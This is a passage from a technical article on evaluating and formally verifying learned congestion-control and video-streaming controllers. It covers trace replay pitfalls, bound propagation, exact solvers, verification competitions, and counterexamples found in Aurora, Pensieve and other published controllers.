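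The same difficulty arises when we count network conditions instead of inputs. With two possible capacities at each of 30 steps, there are again about a billion sequences, and each further step doubles the number. Random sampling can easily miss the few damaging ones, so some researchers search for them directly. Hè and colleagues show that in one case, a fast link with intermittent packet loss, Sage got 94 percent less throughput than BBR, even though Sage's average results were good.

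### When the network differs from the traces

The statistical bound applies only while conditions on the network in use follow the same distribution as the traces. A test on 2,995 traces drawn from office networks gives no bound for a train or a satellite link.

Eliyahu and colleagues argue that this problem is especially serious for learned controllers. In ordinary machine learning, theory can bound how much worse a model will do on new data than on its training data, provided that both come from the same source. A controller trained by reinforcement learning usually has to work in a different environment from the one it trained in. The standard description of its task is a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states, the available actions, the reward, and the probability of each next state after each action. An emulator and the Internet are different processes, so the usual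 guarantees don't hold when a controller trained in an emulator is used on the Internet.

Suppose a controller on the 48 Mbps link doubles its window from 100 packets to 200. This only adds delay if the buffer is as deep as the one in Orca's training, but 80 packets are lost if the buffer holds 20. The controller may have received identical measurements before acting in both cases, even though the best action may differ.

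Eliyahu and colleagues argue that training on live traffic doesn't remove the problem, because a routing change or a new source of traffic can alter network conditions afterwards. Good test results therefore don't guarantee good performance in a new setting, though the evidence on how much performance actually falls is mixed.

Aurora worked well on links more than 20 times as fast as any in its training. Yan and colleagues retrained Fugu every day on Puffer but found no benefit when they compared it with versions up to 11 months old.

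*On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever, 2024) examined the same comparison over almost 900 days. Daily retraining improved picture quality by only 0.17 percent and reduced stalling by about 4 percent on average. But in some months the retrained version stalled half as much as the old one, and in others twice as much. The researchers attribute this variation to the random choice of training data, which contains few unusual connections. Because stalls are so rare, some of the variation may also be due to chance.

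Memento keeps unusual samples and discards common ones. It retrained the model only seven times in nine months, and the model stalled 14 percent less than the version that was never retrained. Yan and colleagues found differences of about that size hard to detect.

On this one service, an ageing controller did little measurable harm on average, but moving a controller from an emulator to the live service did a lot. Ageing may have mattered little because Puffer's audience was stable. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a single user on an unfamiliar network could still make Fugu's performance collapse before anyone could retrain it.

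### When the trace depends on the controller that recorded it

Even a trace from the right network can mislead, because replaying it assumes that the new controller would have met the same conditions as the one in use during the recording. *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) calls this the exogenous trace assumption. The assumption often fails in video streaming, where the trace is usually each download's throughput, which depends on both the link and how much data the player requested.

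A rough calculation for the 48 Mbps link shows why. Suppose a sender starts with ten packets and doubles the number every round trip until the link is full. A download of 150 packets finishes after four round trips, or 100 milliseconds, for an average of 18 Mbps. A download of 1,500 packets spends most of its time at full speed and averages about 41 Mbps. A player that requests small, low-quality pieces of video therefore records a slow trace on a fast link. Anyone who uses that trace to test a player that requests higher-quality video will conclude that high quality would cause stalls.

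Alomar and colleagues measured the resulting error with more than ten months of Puffer data, covering over 230,000 streaming sessions. They set aside one algorithm's sessions and tried to predict its results from the others. Because Puffer assigns algorithms at random, they could compare their predictions with the missing algorithm's true results. Ordinary replay misjudged the share of time stalled by 49 to 68 percent. When they replayed traces recorded under an algorithm called BOLA2 to predict how much video BBA would buffer, the predicted buffer levels resembled BOLA2's more than BBA's.

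CausalSim, the proposed alternative, tries to separate hidden network conditions from the effects of the algorithm. It relies on random assignment, which gives every algorithm the same distribution of those conditions. It first estimates the conditions for each recorded session, then predicts what a different algorithm would have experienced under them. Its errors in predicting stalling ranged from 2 to 28 percent.

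The two methods also ranked the algorithms differently. Alomar and colleagues used CausalSim to tune BOLA1, which is related to BOLA2 and had stalled 82 percent more than BBA. Ordinary replay predicted that the tuned version would stall 1.34 times as much as BBA, but on live traffic with slow connections it stalled 0.7 times as much. This was a single deployment, but the result seems to have lasted, since figures from a later trial by Patel and colleagues imply a ratio of about 0.76 across all connections. CausalSim needs data from a randomised trial, so it makes such trials more useful but does not replace them.

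Congestion-control tests are less prone to this error when the trace records the link's capacity instead of the throughput that one sender achieved. A hand-built trace avoids it completely because the researcher sets the capacity.

Traces recorded on mobile networks are less reliable, since the capacity a device gets can depend on its own demand and on other users. *CellTwin* (2026) compares a live 5G network with CellReplay, an emulator that replays recorded cellular capacity. CellReplay's recording tool competed with a BBR sender and got an equal share of the capacity. When the emulator replayed that share, a video player settled on 4K video at 15 Mbps, but on the live network it settled on a much lower quality.

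Competing traffic causes a similar problem on wired links. If a trace records the capacity left over beside a Cubic sender, it also fixes how much Cubic took. On the real link, Cubic would have taken less beside a more aggressive controller and more beside a gentler one. A replay can't reproduce this response, so researchers studying how controllers share a link have to run the competing sender as well.

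### A benchmark result beside a certificate

A certificate for a single decision holds regardless of how often each input occurs or who recorded a trace. But it depends on the neural network's exact weights, so every retraining requires a new proof. Over nine months, Fugu's daily retraining would have required about 270 proofs, while Memento's schedule would have required only seven.

The table compares an average over replayed traces with a certificate that covers one decision at a time.

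| | Benchmark result | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The runs that produced it and, if the traces are a random sample, other conditions from the same source | Every input in the stated set, including inputs that no test has produced |
| What it describes | Throughput, delay or stalling of the whole system | The relation between the controller's input and its output |
| What it assumes | The traces resemble the conditions of use, and the controller would not have changed them | The verifier is sound, the controller in use is the one it checked, and the inputs met in use lie in the stated set |
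| What refutes it | Repeated runs that give a different average; one failure on a new trace does not contradict an average | A single input in the stated set on which the property fails |
| When it expires | When the controller, the surrounding software or the mix of network conditions changes | When the controller's weights or the calculation of its inputs changes, or when the network produces inputs outside the stated set |

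## What does a certificate state, and how does a machine check it?

A certificate concerns one property of one controller. The property has two parts. Its precondition X is a set of recent measurements, for example all those in which queuing delay has stayed high. Its postcondition Y is a set of acceptable actions. If *s* stands for the measurements from the last *k* steps and π for the policy, the property holds when

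π(*s*) ∈ Y for every *s* ∈ X.

Yang and colleagues define a certificate as a proof that the controller's action falls within Y for every input *s* in X. Any *s* in X for which the action falls outside Y is a counterexample. X usually contains infinitely many inputs, such as every delay between two values, so a verifier can't check them one by one.

### Properties for congestion control

Yang and colleagues scale queuing delay to run from 0 to 1, which gives their rules about long and short queues exact thresholds, and add a rule about noise:

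- If the last *k* delays all lie between 0.75 and 1, the new window must not be larger than the previous one.
- If the last *k* delays all lie between 0 and 0.25, the new window must not be smaller than the previous one.
- If noise changes the measured delay by up to 5 percent either way, the window must stay within 1 percent of its value without noise.

The rules about long and short queues allow any action when the delay lies between 0.25 and 0.75, or when it has just moved from one range to the other. The designers choose the thresholds. Raising 0.75 to 0.9 would make the rule easier to prove, but the rule would cover fewer situations.

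Only the delays vary in these certificates. Yang and colleagues hold throughput, loss and the other measurements, along with the window that Cubic proposes, at the values observed when the controller makes a decision. Each certificate therefore covers one moment of a run, and a new one is computed at every decision. It proves that the controller would have obeyed the rule at any high delay if everything else had been the same. A certificate that covered all values of all six measurements would guarantee much more but would be much harder to obtain.

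Another kind of property, monotonicity, concerns the direction of a response. If the loss rate rises and nothing else changes, for instance, the controller should not send faster. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, express such rules as a comparison between two inputs:

π(*x* + *s*) − π(*x*) ≤ *d* for every *x* ∈ X and every permitted change *s*.

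*s* raises the loss rate by a small amount and leaves the other inputs unchanged, and *d* is a tolerance. For Aurora, which outputs a rate adjustment, a change in output counts as a violation only if it goes from at least +0.25 to at most −0.25. In the robustness check, the reverse change also counts.

Earlier work fixed *x* at one point and varied only *s*, so each proof covered only inputs near that point. Zangooei and colleagues also let *x* range over a whole region. To do this, they give the verifier two copies of the network, one that receives *x* and one that receives *x* + *s*, and compare the outputs.

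Pensieve needs an extra step because it picks one of six video bitrates. Suppose that higher measured throughput must not make it drop three or more levels. Six pairs of bitrates would break this rule, and the verifier checks separately whether each pair can occur. The corresponding rule about noise forbids jumps that large in both directions, so it takes 12 checks.

### Interval bound propagation

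A verifier can handle infinitely many inputs at once by computing with ranges instead of single numbers. Yang and colleagues use the simplest version, interval bound propagation. It starts with a range for each input and computes a range for each unit, layer by layer, until it has a range for the output.

A unit's largest possible weighted sum uses the upper end of the range for every input with a positive weight and the lower end for every input with a negative weight. The smallest sum uses the opposite ends. In most of this work, the curve that the unit then applies is ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*), which replaces negative numbers with zero. It turns a range from *l* to *u* into a range from max(0, *l*) to max(0, *u*).

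Take a tiny controller that reads one delay, *d*, and has two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(2*d* − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(*d*)

window change = h₁ − 1.1 × h₂

The property is the rule about long queues: for every *d* from 0.75 to 1, the window change must not be positive. This network is small enough to check by hand. Both 2*d* − 1 and *d* are positive throughout the range, so the ReLUs change nothing and the window change is 0.9*d* − 1. Its maximum, at *d* = 1, is −0.1, so the window shrinks for every *d* in the range and the property holds.

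Interval bound propagation proceeds as follows:

1. 2*d* − 1 lies between 0.5 and 1, so h₁ does too.
2. h₂ lies between 0.75 and 1.
3. The window change is at most 1 − 1.1 × 0.75 = 0.175 and at least 0.5 − 1.1 × 1 = −0.6.

The resulting range includes positive values, so it does not prove the property. The upper bound of 0.175 combines the largest h₁, which requires a delay of 1, with the smallest h₂, which requires a delay of 0.75, so no single delay can produce both. The method includes this impossible combination because it stores a separate range for each unit and does not record that both depend on the same *d*.

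In Orca, the verifier also has to carry the range through the formula that adjusts Cubic's window. Suppose Cubic proposes 100 packets and the neural network's output *a* lies between −0.2 and 0.1. The window, 2^(2*a*) × 100, then lies between about 76 and 115 packets. This proves that the window doesn't grow if the previous window was 120 packets, but not if it was 110.

### Over-approximation and the cost of splitting

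The computed range is an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible output and perhaps some impossible ones. If this set lies inside Y, so do all the true outputs. Interval bound propagation is therefore sound, meaning it never proves a false property. But it is incomplete, because it can fail to prove a true property, as it did here. After such a failure, the computed range doesn't show whether the property is false or the bounds are just too loose.

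One remedy is to split the input range and check each piece separately. The table shows the result for the tiny controller.

| Equal pieces | Upper bound on the window change, from the lowest delays to the highest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.175 | Not proved |
| 2 | −0.075, +0.0375 | Proved for the lower half only |
| 4 | −0.200, −0.144, −0.088, −0.031 | Proved |

In this example, the computed bound exceeds the true maximum by 1.1 times the width of the piece, so halving the width halves the error. Four pieces are enough because the true maximum is 0.1 below the limit. If it were only 0.001 below, the proof would need about 275 equal pieces. If the true maximum equaled the limit, the property would still hold, but no finite number of pieces would prove it this way.

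The number of pieces also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Cutting each input's range into four gives 64 pieces for three inputs and more than a billion billion for Aurora's 30.

Yang and colleagues divide their delay range into 50 pieces when they evaluate a controller, but only five during training, where speed matters more. The verifier checks each piece with two passes through the network, one for the rule about long queues and one for the rule about short queues. Training ran at 29.6 epochs (rounds of training) per second without the verifier, 17.7 with one piece, 6.2 with five and 3.4 with ten.

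Tighter bounds reduce the need for splitting. Linear bound propagation bounds each unit with linear functions of the inputs instead of two constants. In the tiny controller, it keeps h₁ as 2*d* − 1 and h₂ as *d*, so it obtains 0.9*d* − 1 and proves the property without splitting.

It becomes inexact when a ReLU's input *z* can have either sign. If *z* lies between −1 and 1, for example, the verifier replaces the ReLU's bent graph with a line above it, (*z* + 1)/2, and a line below it, such as 0 or *z*. The region between the lines is again an over-approximation. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts the lines' slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible, according to the tool descriptions in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

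### Exact methods

Exact methods search for an input that satisfies X and breaks Y. Eliyahu and colleagues describe the two possible answers. "UNSAT" (unsatisfiable) means that no such input exists, so the property holds. "SAT" means that one exists, and the solver returns it as a counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but checking an UNSAT answer is much harder.

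These methods work because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. A ReLU with input *z* is either off, with *z* ≤ 0 and output 0, or on, with *z* ≥ 0 and output *z*. Once the solver fixes the state of every ReLU, the network becomes linear, and standard algorithms can quickly decide whether any input meets all the conditions.

Each of the tiny controller's two ReLUs can be on or off, which gives four combinations. If both are on, the window grows only when 0.9*d* − 1 is positive, which requires a delay above 1.11, outside X. If h₁ is off, the delay is at most 0.5, and if h₂ is off, it is at most 0. These delays are also outside X. No combination allows a violation, so the answer is UNSAT and the property holds.

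Changing the weight 1.1 to 0.9 makes the property false. With both ReLUs on, the window change becomes 1.1*d* − 1, which is positive for any delay above about 0.91. A solver might return the counterexample *d* = 0.95, where the window change is +0.045.

A network with *n* ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. Practical solvers try to avoid examining most of them, using three main approaches.

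**Satisfiability solvers** combine arithmetic with logical case analysis. Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced an influential one in *Reluplex* (2017). It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems, by temporarily allowing a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input. The solver then corrects these inconsistencies, and splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only when necessary. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that many problems need no such splits, which makes the method efficient in practice. Marabou, the verifier that Eliyahu and colleagues used, belongs to the same family.

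**Mixed-integer solvers** represent each ReLU's state with a variable *b* that must be 0 or 1. If *z* lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, four inequalities describe the ReLU's output *h* exactly:

*h* ≥ 0, *h* ≥ *z*, *h* ≤ *u* × *b*, *h* ≤ *z* − *l* × (1 − *b*)

Setting *b* = 1 forces *h* = *z*, and setting *b* = 0 forces *h* = 0. A general-purpose optimiser such as Gurobi searches over the values of *b*. Before this search, Zangooei and colleagues compute bounds to find the ReLUs that are always on or always off, since these don't need a *b*. In the tiny controller both ReLUs are always on, so only one combination of on/off states remains.

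In **branch and bound**, the verifier computes a fast bound for the whole region, discards every part where it can prove the property, and splits only the parts where the bound is inconclusive. It can split an input's range or split a ReLU into its on and off states. For the tiny controller, it would discard the lower half of the delay range after the first split and divide only the upper half again, which makes three final pieces instead of four.

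A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it can prove every true property. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes PyRAT, a verifier whose developers state that it is sound and, for ReLU networks, complete. In practice every verifier has a time limit. Zangooei and colleagues stopped each query after 600 seconds and recorded the unfinished ones as "unknown".

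Some tools in the competition give up soundness instead. SobolBox estimates the output range from sampled inputs, so it can miss the true extremes. According to its developer, a SobolBox verdict that a property holds is high-confidence but unsound, which makes it closer to a test result than to a certificate.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

Eliyahu and colleagues cite a proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is therefore easy to check, but no known method quickly finds one whenever it exists. Such a method would also quickly solve a large family of other hard problems.

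A benchmark in the 2026 competition shows the connection by using networks that encode 3-SAT, a classic hard problem. Given a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", the task is to make each variable true or false so that every clause holds. Each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true.

A single ReLU can detect a broken clause. For "A or B or not C", the unit ReLU(C − A − B) outputs 1 when A and B are 0 and C is 1, the only combination that breaks the clause, and 0 for the other seven. Two more ReLUs per variable can rule out in-between values, because ReLU(*x*) − 2 × ReLU(*x* − 0.5) is zero when *x* is 0 or 1 and positive anywhere between. Asking whether some input makes all these clause and variable checks zero is then the same as asking whether the original 3-SAT problem has a solution. The benchmark's networks have the same number of hidden units as this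 construction, one for each clause and two for each variable.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, so a particular controller may still be easy to verify. However, no verifier is guaranteed to answer quickly for every network. Checking a sequence of decisions is harder still, because the solver needs a copy of the network for each decision.

### Why network controllers suit verification

Eliyahu and colleagues count 48 neurons in Aurora and 384 in Pensieve. Aurora's neurons have up to 281 trillion on-off combinations, but bounds usually eliminate most of them. Pensieve is close in size to the aircraft collision-avoidance networks on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex, which have 300 neurons and five inputs. Checking those networks originally took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. The 2026 competition allowed just under two minutes for each check.

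The inputs also have clear meanings, which makes useful properties easier to write. An engineer can describe a long queue as a range of delays, so a property for a congestion controller can cover every case where the queue is long. Nobody can describe all pictures of a stop sign as ranges of pixel values, so properties for image classifiers usually cover only small changes to one picture.

The exact methods cannot analyse some published controllers without changes. Aurora, for example, originally used the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth curve, instead of ReLU. Zangooei and colleagues therefore analysed a version retrained with ReLUs, which performed comparably. Their results apply only to that version.

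### What verifiers could handle in 2025 and 2026

The annual competition gives the broadest comparison. It grew from 16 main benchmarks in 2025 to 24 in 2026. α,β-CROWN won both years by combining linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. In 2026, it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 percent), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in about two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

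The 94 percent is not a success rate for networks in general, because participants voted on which benchmarks to include, the winning team had proposed seven of the 24, and time limits kept the problems manageable. But the benchmarks do include learned controllers for video quality, and monotonicity is one of the properties to be verified. The competition also introduced a standard format for properties that can refer to several copies of a network, as a monotonicity rule must.

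Ladner and colleagues also report results for a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which looks for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without any splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner, but proved only 544 properties. Its weaker hardware and the benchmarks it couldn't handle may explain part of the gap, but the results suggest that verification tools need more effort to prove true properties than to find counterexamples to false ones.

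The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. One competition network has 138 million weights, but some of its properties let only a single pixel vary, which makes them easier to check. The best tools can fail on much smaller image classifiers. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties on six such networks and still ran out of time on 5 percent of them, even though the designers had trained the networks to be easier to verify. For one of the six, the figure was 14 percent.

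The width of the input ranges strongly affects whether a verifier can check a network controller in time. Zangooei and colleagues checked a version of Aurora with nine inputs and layers of 128 units. When each input could vary over the middle 70 percent of its range, Marabou, Gurobi and α,β-CROWN all settled every property within the time limit. With the full ranges, only Gurobi did. The middle 70 percent of all nine ranges covers only about 4 percent of the combined input space, and it leaves out the extremes, where training data is likely to be scarce.

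Pensieve queries also timed out more often as the ranges widened. A version with about 27,000 weights left roughly 45 percent fewer queries unanswered than one with 103,000, although the two earned nearly the same reward in training. For about 60 percent of the queries settled on the larger version, only one of two solvers could finish. An engineer who wants a certificate therefore has good reason to choose the smallest network that performs well and to try more than one verifier.

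## What have verifiers found in published controllers?

In 2021, Eliyahu and colleagues published whiRL, a tool that uses the verifier Marabou to check a controller over several decisions in a row. They tried it on Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM, which schedules jobs on a cluster of computers. These controllers decide repeatedly, so a single bad decision may do little harm, and it matters more whether a controller can keep making bad decisions indefinitely.

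### How whiRL chains decisions

whiRL joins *k* copies of the neural network into one larger network. The first copy receives the measurements before the first decision, the second copy receives those before the second decision, and so on. The user supplies rules that link each set of measurements to the next.

The main rule for Aurora is that successive inputs must share 27 of their 30 numbers. Eight copies of the network take 240 numbers in total, but only 51 can vary freely, which makes the search much smaller.

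whiRL handles two kinds of property. A safety property forbids a bad decision, for example holding the rate when most packets are getting lost. To break it, the solver needs a sequence of up to *k* decisions that contains a bad one. A liveness property requires a good decision to come eventually. To break that, whiRL looks for a loop, meaning a sequence with no good decision that returns to measurements it has already been through. Aurora, as whiRL models it, always responds to the same input in the same way, so if the network also repeats itself, the loop can continue for ever.

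This method is called bounded model checking. A counterexample with two decisions is enough to show that a property is false. But if whiRL finds no loop among eight decisions, there could still be one among nine. The computation needed grows quickly with *k*, since eight copies of Aurora's 48-neuron network have 384 neurons.

### Four requirements for Aurora

Eliyahu and colleagues defined two situations. In excellent conditions, every packet arrives in all ten intervals, and latency hardly changes and stays within 1 percent of the lowest the connection has had. Under heavy loss, latency is just as low, but the sender sends at least twice as many packets as arrive. The second situation represents a link with so little buffer that excess packets are lost instead of waiting.

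| Requirement | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| In excellent conditions, Aurora must not hold the same rate for ever | No violation for *k* up to 10 | Seconds |
| In excellent conditions, Aurora must eventually raise its rate | Violated at *k* = 2 | Seconds |
| Under heavy loss, Aurora must cut its rate at the next decision | Violated at *k* = 1 | Seconds |
| Under heavy loss, Aurora must eventually cut its rate | No violation for *k* up to 8 | Seconds for *k* up to 3, hours for 7 and 8, no answer within 24 hours for 9 and 10 |

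The violation in excellent conditions looks the most serious. Aurora keeps cutting its rate until it reaches the minimum, and stays there although the link has spare capacity. If the neural network's output is −1 each time, the rate halves every 28 decisions. In the counterexample for heavy loss, Aurora keeps its rate constant while the loss is high and fluctuating.

Passing the first requirement means little, because only an output of exactly 0 counts as holding the rate. A controller would pass if it changed its rate by one part in a million, or if it kept cutting its rate forever.

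More training of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped. Eliyahu and colleagues checked Aurora throughout seven training episodes. The two requirements it met at the end already held after the first episode, and the other two failed throughout. They suspect that the reward penalizes some mistakes so heavily that the network learns to avoid them early, while it never learns to avoid others.

### Pensieve and DeepRM

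Pensieve should not fetch a whole video at the lowest quality when each piece downloads faster than it plays. For every *k* from 2 to 8, whiRL found a counterexample, with videos 12 to 36 seconds long. whiRL found no violation of the opposite requirement, that Pensieve should not keep choosing higher qualities when downloads are slow and the player has almost no video stored. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest that Pensieve's reward, which heavily penalises stalls, made it too cautious. That fits the live results from Puffer, where Pensieve had worse picture quality than a simple fixed rule.

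Their account of DeepRM is inconsistent. They list four requirements and report that only the first held. The first is that DeepRM should start one of five small jobs when half the cluster is free, but the sentence reporting the result describes the second, that DeepRM should start a single large job when the whole cluster is free.

A later proof indicates that the small-jobs requirement is the one that held. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) proves that when the queue is full of identical jobs, DeepRM always prefers starting the second job to waiting, however busy the cluster is. DeepRM therefore starts small jobs when there is room, but it also tries to start jobs when there is none, so the two requirements that tell it to wait when the cluster is full fail every time. Someone who had checked only the small-jobs requirement would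 have certified DeepRM despite these failures.

### From bounded checks to proofs

Amir, Schapira and Katz obtained this result with whiRL 2.0, which adds a method called *k*-induction. For a liveness property, the solver searches for *k* consecutive decisions, none of them good. The sequence can start from any measurements and doesn't have to form a loop. If no such sequence exists, any *k* consecutive decisions include a good one, so the property holds for runs of any length.

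If the solver finds a sequence, the property may still be true, because the sequence might start from measurements that no real run produces, or might lead to a good decision one step later. whiRL 2.0 therefore searches for a real violation with bounded model checking, then attempts a proof by *k*-induction. If both fail, it raises *k* by one and tries again.

Amir and colleagues used this method to prove that Aurora eventually cuts its rate under heavy loss, the requirement on which whiRL had timed out. The proof needed *k* = 5 and took about four and a half hours. It guarantees at least one cut in every five decisions while heavy loss lasts, but sets no minimum size for the cut. A controller could satisfy the property and still increase its rate by about 10 percent every five decisions, by raising it 2.5 percent four times and cutting it 0.025 percent once.

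The new tool also proved the Pensieve requirement for slow downloads in about 20 minutes. According to the paper's appendix, the proof covers only download times from 4 to 15 seconds, in steps of 0.1 seconds, and rules out only the highest video quality.

A third proof conflicts with the earlier work. Amir and colleagues report proving, with *k* = 2, that Aurora eventually raises its rate in excellent conditions. whiRL had found a violation of this requirement, also at *k* = 2. If the proof is right, Aurora can't make two consecutive decisions in these conditions without raising its rate, but whiRL's counterexample shows it doing so. The two results can't both be true of the same network over the same ranges.

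The paper on whiRL 2.0 doesn't mention the conflict. In slides for the same work, Amir and colleagues list "eventual change" and "eventual increase" as separate properties, so the paper may have proved the weaker property but described it as the stronger one. Or they may have used a different trained copy of Aurora or a narrower definition of excellent conditions. The code for both tools is public, and rerunning it should settle the question, but neither result is safe to rely on until someone does.

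whiRL 2.0 can also search for the point at which a property starts to fail. For heavy loss, it repeatedly halves a range of loss levels to find where Aurora begins to cut its rate reliably. Amir and colleagues ran this search on several copies of Aurora that they had trained on the same data to similar rewards. Some copies failed only when the ratio of packets sent to packets received varied by a factor of two or more within the history. In others, failure depended on how high the ratio was. These copies had learned different rules, and their rewards in training gave no sign of it.

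### Choosing models that generalise

An engineer needs a way to choose between copies that earn equal rewards but behave differently on unfamiliar networks. In *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024) propose keeping the copies that agree with one another, because they expect good policies to make similar decisions and bad ones to go wrong in different ways.

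Their procedure has three steps:

1. For each pair of networks, a verifier finds the largest difference between their outputs on any input in the unfamiliar range.
2. Each network's disagreement score is the average of these differences over all its pairs.
3. The program removes the quarter of the networks with the highest scores, recalculates the scores for the rest, and repeats until the remaining scores are nearly equal.

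To test this on Aurora, researchers trained more than 100 copies that differed only in the random numbers used in training, and kept 16 that did well on familiar links. In training, Aurora had started each connection at 0.3 to 1.5 times the link's capacity. In the new tests, it started at up to eight times the capacity of a link with a shallow buffer. This caused extreme packet loss, and only seven of the 16 copies coped with it.

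The procedure removed all nine of the others and kept three good copies. *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2023), the shorter conference version, adds that the best performer was among the three and that the first four copies removed were the four worst. The Aurora experiments took 24,000 verifier queries, and all but 12 of them finished within 12 hours.

Each query rigorously establishes how far two networks can differ, but the final choice still depends on the assumption that good networks agree. If most of the copies had learned the same mistake, the procedure could have kept those and removed the good ones. The procedure also discarded four of the seven good copies, which is a small loss when training another copy takes little compute.

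Amir and colleagues also tried replacing the verifier with gradient search, which needs less computation and did almost as well on Aurora. Gradient search starts from one input and changes it step by step in the direction that increases the difference between two networks, but it can miss the true maximum. On the 16 copies above, the better version of the search matched the verifier for 104 of the 120 pairs. They tried the search with three removal rules and also on a second set of Aurora copies, and only good copies remained in seven of the nine combinations. The verifier left only good copies every time. Its advantage was larger on two standard control problems unrelated to networking, where gradient search failed under every removal rule.

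### diffRL and whole ranges of inputs

whiRL's properties for Aurora cover narrow situations, such as latency within 1 percent of its minimum. Zangooei and colleagues built diffRL in 2026 to check much wider ranges. As described earlier, it gives two copies of one policy slightly different inputs and compares their outputs. Their Aurora variant had nine inputs, three figures for each of three intervals, and had to meet three requirements when inputs changed by up to 0.01:

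- If slightly more packets get through, Aurora must not switch from speeding up to slowing down.
- If latency is slightly closer to its minimum, Aurora must not switch from speeding up to slowing down.
- If all nine inputs change slightly, the direction of Aurora's decision must not reverse.

All three requirements held when each input was limited to the middle 70 percent of its range, but failed over the full ranges. The successful proofs therefore cover only about 4 percent of the input space, and Zangooei and colleagues don't report where in the other 96 percent the failures lie.

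The missing parts may include the most ordinary conditions. On an uncongested link, latency is at its minimum and every packet gets through, so both ratios are at their possible limits. If the full ranges extend to those limits, cutting 15 percent from each end removes these conditions. The proofs would then not apply to an uncongested link or to any of the situations that whiRL examined.

The violations may be fairly mild. In this version, Aurora's network outputs an average change in rate, and the sender draws the actual change at random around that average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the mildest violation, where the average moves from +0.25 to −0.25, the chance that one draw raises the rate and the next lowers it is about 48 percent. If the average stayed at +0.25, the chance would still be about 21 percent.

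Zangooei and colleagues checked versions of Pensieve saved at different points in training. Early versions broke the rule about rising throughput more often than later ones. A few violations remained at the end of training, and some later versions failed checks that earlier ones had passed.

### A wireless allocator

The most extreme counterexample came from CMARS, a controller that divides a mobile network's radio capacity between groups of users with different service agreements. It reads 19 measurements, each scaled from 0 to 1, and chooses how many units of capacity a group receives. In one version with 30 units, changing the measurements by at most 0.001 moved the allocation from 3 units to 29.

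Such a change is a tenth of a percent of each input's range, well within ordinary measurement error. The network had few active devices, little traffic and no recent breaches of the service agreements at the time, so an allocation of 29 units would mostly waste capacity, at least until other users needed it. In a version with 15 units, a small change could hurt users straight away, because it cut the allocation from 9 units to 1 while queues were about half full and many devices were active.

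The 30-unit version was one of the two that satisfied the most checks. It took 210 queries just to check this version's robustness to noise. A controller can therefore pass a high share of its queries and still make a very large error on one that it fails.

### Timeouts and differences between solvers

The results also depended on the solver. On the two smaller CMARS networks, only Gurobi settled every query, taking at most ten minutes for each. On a deeper network with 15 units, Marabou found up to 30 percent more violations than Gurobi. On a deeper network with 30 units, Gurobi proved more queries than Marabou, and α,β-CROWN settled every query.

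Most of these differences come from timeouts. But Zangooei and colleagues also write that α,β-CROWN found fewer violations than Marabou. If this applies to the network on which α,β-CROWN settled every query, the two solvers must have given opposite answers to at least one query, and one of them is wrong. The published description is unclear, and the remark may instead refer to the networks on which α,β-CROWN ran out of time.

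### Were these the published controllers?

None of the Aurora results applies to the network that Jay and colleagues originally tested. Eliyahu and colleagues checked a version retrained with ReLUs, as did Zangooei and colleagues. Both retrained versions performed about as well as the original, but similar rewards are weak evidence of similar behaviour. Amir and colleagues had 16 copies that earned high rewards, and nine of them failed on unfamiliar links.

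Eliyahu and colleagues also changed how Pensieve and DeepRM choose actions. The original networks assign a probability to each option and pick one at random according to those probabilities, while the checked versions always take the most likely option. The researchers acknowledge that randomness can help a controller escape from a bad state. So the original Pensieve might sometimes leave the lowest quality when the checked version would stay there. whiRL's checks also left out the hand-written rules that some published systems use to override the network's worst decisions.

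The new versions are still useful as examples of what this kind of training can produce.

### Thresholds chosen by hand

Eliyahu and colleagues call their choice of thresholds "fairly ad hoc". On the 48 Mbps link from the earlier example, latency within 1 percent of its minimum means at most one packet is waiting in the queue. The heavy-loss property uses the same limit, so it doesn't cover the 20-packet buffer described earlier, which raises latency by 20 percent when full. Yet Orca did badly with buffers of that size. The property also excludes a sender that loses 30 percent of its packets, because the loss threshold is 50 percent.

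diffRL's proofs depend on similar choices, such as allowing Pensieve to drop two quality levels when throughput rises slightly. Searching for the point at which a property begins to fail, as whiRL 2.0 does, gives an engineer more information than a pass or fail at one threshold. But someone still has to choose which measurement to vary and fix the ranges of the others.

### Could the counterexamples happen?

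whiRL requires successive histories to match, but otherwise lets the network respond in any way within the stated ranges. Like any over-approximation, this doesn't weaken a proof, but a counterexample may contain measurements that no real network would produce. diffRL's counterexamples have the same weakness, because the intervals in a history need not be consistent with one another.

Some counterexamples seem more realistic than others. A sender that uses less than the link's capacity normally measures low latency and no loss, and it still does if it cuts its rate. If the disputed Aurora counterexample is correct, a real connection could plausibly get stuck this way. It is harder to imagine a link on which loss fluctuates above 50 percent while latency hardly changes.

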